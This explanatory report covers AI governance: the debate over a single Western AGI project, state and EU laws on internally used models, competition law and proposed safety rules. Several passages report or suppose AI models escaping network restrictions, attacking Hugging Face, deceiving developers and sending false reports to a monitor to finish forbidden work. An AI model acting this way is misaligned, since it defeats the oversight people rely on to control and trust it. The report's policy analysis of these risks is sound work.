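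Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two situations in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024; revised March 2025). They use "western" to mean mostly American, because they assumed that nobody outside the United States and China could build AGI soon. They use "centralising" to mean merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one. Either would need a lot of government help.

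### Racing within the West

Companies that fear falling behind may neglect safety, and a merger would remove the rivals they fear. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project could still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety. A company may scrutinise its rivals' models, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one and can tell which products are safer.

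*AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the case against a single project, but it acknowledges that several developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. Aaron Scher, who wrote the most detailed criticism in the essay's comments, said he had seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year, and little sharing of safety research that companies could apply to their products. Amodei later said that rivals adopted a safety practice after losing recruits to Anthropic. This is some evidence against Scher's view, though Amodei was describing his own company's success.

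Customers may not push companies very hard either. In 2025 a commenter pointed out that several companies were selling models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the commenter, had switched to these models because they were more capable. A model that hid its aims would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about. One of the essay's writers agreed and had become more worried about racing, but doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better. The writer still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

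### Racing with China

A country with a large lead has less reason to hurry. If the United States pooled its companies' chips in one project, it might get far enough ahead of China to pause when the most dangerous systems arrived.

Hadshar and Davidson see several ways this could fail. China might centralise its own research, perhaps more efficiently. It might try harder to steal American weights, or to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find a pause politically impossible, however large its lead. Hadshar and Davidson say the overall effect is unclear, but their best guess is that the race would intensify.

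Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his co-authors made a similar argument in March 2025. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* (2025), they wrote that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will accept lasting inferiority or mass death without trying to prevent it, and that it "risks prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". They were criticizing a government drive for supremacy. A company that became a monopoly through better research might alarm China's leaders less at first, but probably not once its lead was big enough to have military value.

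### Would centralising slow progress?

One commenter thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important point, that centralising AI development would slow progress massively. Another asked whether the Manhattan Project was a counterexample. The first replied that the project had sped up work on the atomic bomb because almost nobody in the West had been doing any, so there was nothing to centralise.

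The first commenter preferred a comparison with nuclear fusion. In this account, many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, until supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government funding and progress became very slow. Another reader suspected that researchers had pooled their money because fusion was so hard, since recent progress seems to have come from better magnets, materials and electronics. It is unclear from the history which explanation is right.

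A more convincing argument is that merging competing companies into one project removes the chance for the best-run company to pull ahead. The speed of an AI project depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, training data, experiments and faulty code, so a badly run project with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. A merged project's progress would depend on whichever managers it happened to get.

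It is also unclear whether slower progress would be bad. The essay counts bureaucracy against centralising because it could shrink the American lead. Davidson accepted that bureaucracy could reasonably count in favour, since a delay would leave more time to solve alignment. But he didn't want a general slowdown that also made people less competent, because reducing risk needs competent people too.

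Advocates of a single project should therefore hope for one that can stop at the right moment, rather than one that is always slow. Another commenter thought a central project would be better at stopping, because its researchers could investigate early signs of scheming before going further. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in 2026 despite having close rivals, but only for weeks.

### One set of weights or several?

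A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. It might also have more employees whom spies could try to recruit. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 in total, while a national project that expanded to beat China might have 1,000.

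Scher used made-up numbers to argue that stealing model weights is much easier when there are several projects. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a central project, and the same chance against each of three separate companies. The chance of succeeding against at least one company is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the thief has to divide the effort and the chance falls to 33% per company, the chance of at least one success is still about 70%. On these figures, the central project is safer unless its greater value as a target attracts enough extra attacks to raise the thief's chance above 70%.

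In reply to a similar objection, Hadshar argued that security only needs to be good enough, even if a single project's would be better. She expected that the government could strongly protect two to five projects. The essay concludes that centralising would probably do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

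Another commenter objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. If a merger speeds up research, the single project will have more dangerous weights to protect by then, and will have had less time to prepare. It would be fairer to compare them when their models are equally capable. But if centralising slows research, this objection favours the single project.

### How many chances for a disaster?

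Scher mainly argued that each extra project adds another chance of building a misaligned AI. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned AIs. A misaligned AI could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. Building an aligned AI three months before someone else builds a misaligned one might therefore not help much. He wanted as few draws as possible, with careful inspection of each.

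Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no equal than about one that had to contend with powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that one responsible company could improve everyone's prospects, for example by sharing an alignment method that worked for more capable models. Scher thought such sharing, if it happened, had a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but he doubted companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

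Some invented numbers show how much depends on these assumptions. A disaster here means that people lose control of an AI or that someone uses it to seize power.

| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent projects with a 10% chance each | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
| The same three, if racing raises each chance to 15% | 1 − 0.85³ | 39% |
| One project at 10%, with a separate 20% chance of abusing its power | 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) | 28% |
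| One project at 10%, with a separate 10% chance of abusing its power | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) | 19% |
| Three projects at 10% that share every flaw, so all fail or none does | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent projects at 10%, where half of all failures are contained by the others | 1 − 0.95³ | 14% |

Without racing, three projects are slightly safer than one, with a risk of 27% compared with 28%, but the single project is clearly safer if the three would race. If the single project has only a 10% chance of abusing its power, it is safer than three independent projects even without racing. The two arrangements are equally safe when the single project's chance of abuse is 19% without racing, or about 32% with it.

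The first two cases assume that none of the three projects would abuse its power. If there were a 5% chance that one of them did, the first total would rise from 27% to 31%, and the single project would be safer.

The comparison also depends on whether the projects fail independently. Developers copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and buy similar training material, so they may share the same hidden flaw. If half of each project's 10% risk came from a shared flaw, the total risk from three projects would be about 19%, between the extremes of 10% and 27%. Shared flaws weaken Scher's argument because extra projects add less risk. But they also weaken the reply to it, because a rival's AI with the same flaw is unlikely to contain the failure.

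Nobody can measure these probabilities, and a small change in any of them can reverse the ranking. The example is still useful for finding where two people disagree. They might, for instance, be equally worried about misalignment and differ only on how likely a single project is to abuse its power.

### Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising development in a single project would probably be harmful overall, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, and fewer outside experts could expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can follow one project in more detail than five.

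A government could write safeguards into the project's rules, such as public reports on its models or a ban on political lobbying. The two writers point out that officials can reverse these policies, while a company with rivals has to keep serving customers to survive. They had not seen a convincing plan to stop a powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

They hold this view with little confidence and say that nobody should be very confident in centralising. Their view rests partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. One reader thought the whole argument depended on that figure. If AI systems are likely to escape control, it matters less how many people share power over them and more whether the first project to succeed is careful.

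Part of the dispute is about what "centralisation" means. Scher thought that rules strict enough to restrain several companies would amount to centralisation, because some central body would decide who could train what. Davidson used the word only for a single project that does all the pretraining. Under his definition, several companies could agree on limits, or accept them from a regulator, without becoming a monopoly.

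The two writers also deny that a single project is inevitable. The cost of training may reduce the number of developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Who would run the single project?

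| Arrangement | What it could improve | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | The leader can pause for as long as its lead lasts | Private owners hold the power, and rivals keep racing to catch up |
| National government project | No domestic race, and stronger security | One government controls both the AI and the army |
| Restricted pretraining project | One body trains the base models, and rival companies sell products made from them | A fault or hidden loyalty in the base model reaches every product |
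| International project | Other countries can block some decisions | Slow decisions, and a dominant member that may break the agreement |

A private monopoly has only some of the advantages of a merger. If a company gets a year ahead by doing better research, its competitors still exist and may hurry to catch up. The company can pause for at most a year before one of them does, or less if someone steals its weights. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a government could limit such a lead by making the company sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

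A government project could stop other developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how a US president might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. The government could take the computing power that frontier training needs, in effect banning such training elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. People disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The paper also warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security. One commenter on the Forethought essay worried about whom the president would appoint to run such a project.

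### One project that only trains the base model

Another proposal is meant to end the domestic race without giving one organisation the whole industry. The essay mentions it briefly, and a comment beneath the essay gives the details.

A single project would do the pretraining and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. Its only other work would be the further training needed for those tasks, including turning models into agents for AI research. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products from them and compete to sell access. Because the project couldn't sell to the public, it couldn't charge customers monopoly prices. It also couldn't use its AI or large profits to lobby or shape public opinion.

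The comment acknowledges that an international race could continue and that it isn't yet known whether such limits would hold. The exception for research agents looks especially risky because it leaves the project with a powerful internal model for building successors, and no domestic rival would have an equally capable model to check the results.

The companies could also start a new race in reinforcement learning. The proposal allows only the central project to increase the computing power used in pretraining, but more reinforcement learning can also make models much more capable. To prevent this race, a regulator would have to limit reinforcement learning too.

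### An international project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a much more detailed design. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong but wants a plan ready in case political opinion suddenly changes.

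Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* draws its model for governing AGI from Intelsat, the organisation that built a global satellite network. It reports that member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system, and that a private company created by the US government ran Intelsat for the first 15 years.

The AGI version would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join, but could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

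The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it is trained to follow, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need the support of at least five other founders to make one.

The design also includes physical checks, in case the United States tries to take over. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Countries outside the project that didn't train frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't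 use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

These checks have weak points. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, expresses doubt that the United States would accept the kill switches. A milder alternative would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. The draft treaty in the note also requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the requirement for the founders' separate consent. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity without getting votes. If they bought all of it and the treaty counted only voting equity, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68%, which is enough to make major decisions alone.

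Forethought expects this project to be more legitimate than an American one and less likely to lead to a dictatorship, but more bureaucratic and possibly harder to secure. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but concentrate more power. A project led by the United Nations would have more legitimacy, but its members might have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a deadlock in the Security Council could stop it.

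The author still tentatively favours the international project but has become more hesitant since first writing the note. One reason is that AI doing AI research may speed up progress only modestly. Another is that companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons, in which case a monopoly would still concentrate power but bring fewer benefits.

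## What does the law require of a model that is never released?

Most legal duties on frontier AI begin when a company gives a model to someone else. California, New York and Illinois also regulate how large developers use their models internally, and the European Union may too, depending on how courts read its AI Act. These laws mostly require a company to write down how it manages the dangers and to send summaries to officials. None of them requires it to ask permission before its staff use a new model.

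### Which companies the state laws cover

The three states use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue of companies that control it, or that it controls, also counts.

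These laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, which for a large developer includes summaries of its risk assessments. It doesn't have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally. A limited release such as Project Glasswing probably does require one, because Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for real work and not mainly to evaluate it.

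The revenue threshold leaves out a company that sells nothing. If Safe Superintelligence trained the world's most capable model with less than $500 million in annual revenue, it wouldn't have to send any of the three states a summary of the risks from internal use. It would have to report the most serious incidents, but the civil penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a sole frontier developer could stay below the threshold for years.

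### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also explain how they secure unreleased weights.

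Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. It also doesn't directly require the company to assess each internal model, so how often and how thoroughly the company does this depends largely on its own framework. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

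The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But few incidents qualify. Theft of the weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. If a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring or other controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

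A spy could therefore copy the weights of a company's best model without the company having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's long-running model got past restrictions doesn't seem reportable either, because the model openly described what it was doing. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company and materially increased catastrophic risk.

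SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

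Under SB 53, a covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed this definition. An engineer who doesn't work on risk but notices something alarming has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist, as Mills's sources did.

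### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the wording of California's law, but it gives New York more control. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often. Officials can add reporting requirements through regulations and share the summaries with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing covers incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention these summaries.

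The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company could avoid the Act by training and using a model entirely in California, but it would have to stop its New York staff from using the model. The Act has no whistleblower section.

The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, later in 2026. It combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's faster incident reports and adds a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. The Act sets no separate start date for the internal-use summaries, so companies apparently must provide them from 2027, before they have to publish a framework for making the assessments.

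| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
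| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

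The penalties are small for the largest companies. If a developer sent none of its four required summaries in a year, and each counted as a violation, it would owe California up to $4 million and New York up to $10 million. Anthropic, with reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, took in $10 million in less than an hour and a half on average. A lawsuit by a state's Attorney General could still embarrass a company, and might unsettle its investors more than the fine would.

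### Enforcement since October 2026

New York has been preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a new online portal by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state also opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' frameworks. The Act doesn't mention the centre, so the centre would apparently need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

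On 17 November the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that state guidance now sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries.

California isn't publicly known to have penalised any developer under SB 53. In September it passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The state published recommendations for stricter legislation on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

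The federal government has so far favoured self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026), so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

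### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats models and systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds things like an interface, tools and connections to its computers. The Act applies to a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use", so a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent has probably put a system into service.

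Most of the EU AI Act's duties for AI systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring. The duties most relevant to a frontier developer, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to providers of general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) brings those models under the Act when a company places them on the market, but doesn't mention putting them into service.

Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo's earlier paper, give an argument that the Act covers internal models. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Companies usually have to connect an internal model to tools and infrastructure before it can do useful work, so most internal models would be covered.

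The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 2. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article leaves out. Recital 97 also makes an exception for a model that a company uses in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that internal research is such a process.

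Whether the Act covers an internal model may therefore depend on what the model does. The case for coverage is fairly strong if the model writes most of the code behind products that a company sells in Europe, or generates training data for them, because it is hard to call that work inessential. The case is much weaker for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no products for its model to be essential to. The Act also requires some connection with the EU, so it might not cover a model that only staff in San Francisco use.

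### How far does the EU's research exemption reach?

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

On a broad reading of the Act, a model that only runs AI experiments counts as a scientific instrument, and everything a company does with it before a release counts as development. A company could then use such a model for years without any duties under the Act.

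Kwon and Casper read both exemptions narrowly. They think Article 2(6) is meant for cases such as models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the problem. Speeding up the development of commercial models is product research, which in their view doesn't qualify. They read Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any use, so the exemption would end once the company put a system into service for its own staff.

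The words "sole purpose" support the narrow reading of Article 2(6), since a model that also drafts contracts for the legal department has more than one purpose. Article 2(8) is less clear, because staff often use a model for real work while they are still training it. No court has yet ruled on either question.

### What the EU would learn if its rules applied

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's computing threshold or the provider learns that it will. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than any of the American penalties.

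The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories write a safety framework, assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and report serious incidents. They also submit a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. Charnock and colleagues quote a passage requiring this report to cover a model's use in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They object that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about such use.

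Kwon and Casper say that for internal-only systems, officials mainly receive the general framework, because the Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should also have to submit the Model Report. If it doesn't, the Code doesn't apply to that model at all, because it covers only models within the Act's scope.

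### Testing the three gaps

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They identified three gaps in frontier AI regulation: unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with constantly changing models, and officials' dependence on companies for information.

Kwon and Casper treat "extensive" internal use as the threshold at which duties begin, and point out that the laws in California and New York never define it. The word matters less than they suggest, because it appears only in the part of the framework about reviewing risks before a company decides to deploy a model or use it extensively. The summaries and the duty to manage risk refer simply to internal use. A company could still call early use "testing", but it couldn't escape these duties by saying that its use wasn't extensive. The revenue threshold is a clearer gap in the state laws,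 and the uncertainty in the EU is as serious as Kwon and Casper say.

To show how an assessment can become outdated, they imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then improves it every day through February with further training and new tools. Each change is too small for the company to consider it worth disclosing, but by March the model can do far more than it could in January.

The state laws require a company's framework to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. But those disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany deployment to third parties, so even a huge change to a model that never leaves the company requires no separate disclosure. Officials may have to wait for the next summary to learn of it. The EU's Code handles this better because signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially,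 for example when it gets more tools, though the company still judges what is material.

The most serious gap is that officials depend on companies for information. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no explicit right to inspect a company, test its models or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General could seek records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect wrongdoing.

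New York's registration rule requires a company to give its name, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the state publishes a list of registered companies. This helps officials find the companies but not their models, because a registration doesn't have to mention internal models.

Illinois comes closest to requiring independent checks. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer can see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, not whether a particular model is safe, so a company that fully follows a weak framework could pass. The company may also redact the auditor's report before publishing it or giving it to officials.

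### One model's year

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue finishes training a frontier model in January 2027. It has signed the EU's Code and already sells other models. From February, staff in San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Dublin use the new model for research and coding. The company never sells the model or shares it with a partner.

In March the company allows the model to edit the code that trains its successor. In June the model evades a network restriction and tells its user what it has done. In September a thief copies the weights, but nobody is hurt. In November the model sends false reports to its monitor to finish a job the company has forbidden. The company concludes that this deception has materially increased catastrophic risk.

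Every three months, the company sends California a summary, in which it might say that it has assessed its internal models and considers the risk acceptable. The law doesn't require the company to name the model, give its test scores, or mention the model's new permission to edit training code. The company doesn't have to report what happened in June, because the model deceived nobody, or the September theft, because nobody was injured. It must report the November deception to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. If the company had decided that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, it wouldn't have had to file an incident report.

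| Officials in | What they must have received by the end of December | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| California | The summaries due that year and the November incident report | The model's name, abilities and permissions, and the events of June and September |
| New York | The same, plus the company's registration | The same |
| Illinois | Registration, the November report and apparently the summaries | The same, with no audit due until 2028 |
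| EU, if internal use counts as placing on the market | A notification, a Model Report with updates, and reports of serious incidents | Whether the company's account is accurate |
| EU, if it doesn't count | Nothing about this model | That the model exists |

Under the wider reading of EU law, the Commission would probably also hear about the theft, because the Code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents. The texts allow the odd result that officials in Brussels learn that someone has stolen an American company's best model while officials in California don't.

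The public could read the company's framework on its website. They might learn of the November incident from the annual reports that California and New York are due to produce in January 2028, but those reports combine incidents and omit company names.

If the company had no revenue, the three states would be entitled only to the report on the November incident.

### What competition law can do

Competition law allows a company to be far ahead of its rivals. In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies when a company gains or keeps monopoly power by improperly shutting out rivals. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". EU law similarly forbids abusing a dominant position but not holding one. A company that became the only frontier developer through better research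 alone would generally not violate either law.

Authorities could act if the developer used its position to keep others out, for example by signing exclusive contracts that left rivals without enough chips, or by refusing to sell its older models to customers who also bought from a competitor. They can also block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, such as the leading developer's purchase of its closest rival. That power wouldn't prevent a monopoly if the leader pulled ahead without a merger.

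A company that refuses to sell its best model has a strong position in American law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a complaint that a telephone company had given rivals poor access to its network. It found no breach of the Sherman Act and confirmed that even a monopolist is usually free to choose its customers.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is a narrow exception. A company that ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that owner its lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable business, apparently to harm a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court stressed that the services at issue had never been on sale to the public. The same is true of an internal-only model. A developer would face more legal risk if it had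 been selling a model profitably to a software company, then launched a competing product and cut that customer off.

A would-be customer has a slightly better chance under European law. Under the test from *Bronner* (1998), a case about a newspaper's home-delivery network, a dominant company may have to share something if a competitor can't do business without it, refusing would eliminate all competition from that competitor, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Google's Android Auto, but only for platforms that the owner developed for others to use as well. A developer that built a model purely for its own staff could argue that the stricter test still applies.

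If a competitor met that test, an authority could order the developer to offer access on fair terms, most likely through a programming interface rather than by handing over the weights. The developer could respond that the model was too dangerous to sell, and the authority would need a way to check that claim. The authority would also have to show that the developer was dominant in some market, which is difficult if it sells nothing.

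Competition law could discourage developers from agreeing to hold models back. A company may decide on its own to keep its best model internal, but if several rivals agreed to do so, a competition authority might treat the agreement as an unlawful restriction on supply, even if they had made it for safety.

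## Which proposed rules would reduce the risks?

American state laws make the largest developers describe the risks of their internal models, but mostly leave them free to decide what to do about those risks. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, researchers, commentators and members of Congress made several proposals that would limit that freedom. Almost all deal with internal deployment and would work in much the same way whether there were five frontier developers or one.

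### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to frontier developers. The technology site Diario TI summarised its five parts:

| Principle | What the law would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally | Companies write the assessments themselves |
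| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release | Tests may miss the danger |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access close to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Speed limit | A much more capable new model can't help to build later ones for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work | Older models can continue the research |
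| Pacing | Regulators block models that pass a capability threshold without matching progress in safety | Amodei suggests no thresholds |

The biggest change from current law is that regulators could stop a company from using a model internally. At present, a company can let a new model edit its successor's training code without asking anyone.

Zvi likes the idea of risk assessments but doubts that a law could make them honest. In his reading of the essay, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law but treats another as its real policy. A less careful company could fill in the required sections without looking hard for problems. Independent audits would help, but he thinks Amodei still has to explain what happens to a company that does badly in one. The power to block a model partly answers this, provided the law says which results justify blocking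 one.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the deeper objection that regulators can't judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Approval could then amount to "safety-washing", as Common Dreams (2026) reports. This is a serious problem for the second principle, but less so for the waiting period, which applies even when tests find nothing wrong.

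Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would support such a law. Bullock said the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and allowed the government to block a model only when it posed an imminent, catastrophic danger. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic could resolve Bullock's doubt by backing a specific bill that contains them.

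### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Under his proposal, a qualified agency could greatly extend the initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days and covers each new model that advances the frontier. The company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

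The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how little delay those 14 days would add. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop its AI. If no progress happened during the six waits, they would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. With 90-day waits, the same calculation gives 540 days.

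These are upper limits, because a company doesn't stop work while it waits. Its staff can still use the previous model, which is usually not far behind. Suppose research with the previous model goes half as fast as it would with the new one. In a 90-day wait, the company gets through work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so it loses only the other 45. In general:

days lost per generation = length of wait × (1 − speed with the old model ÷ speed with the new model)

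The next table applies this to six generations, with invented speeds.

| Wait per model | No work during the wait | Old model gives half the speed | Old model gives two-thirds of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 28 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 180 days |

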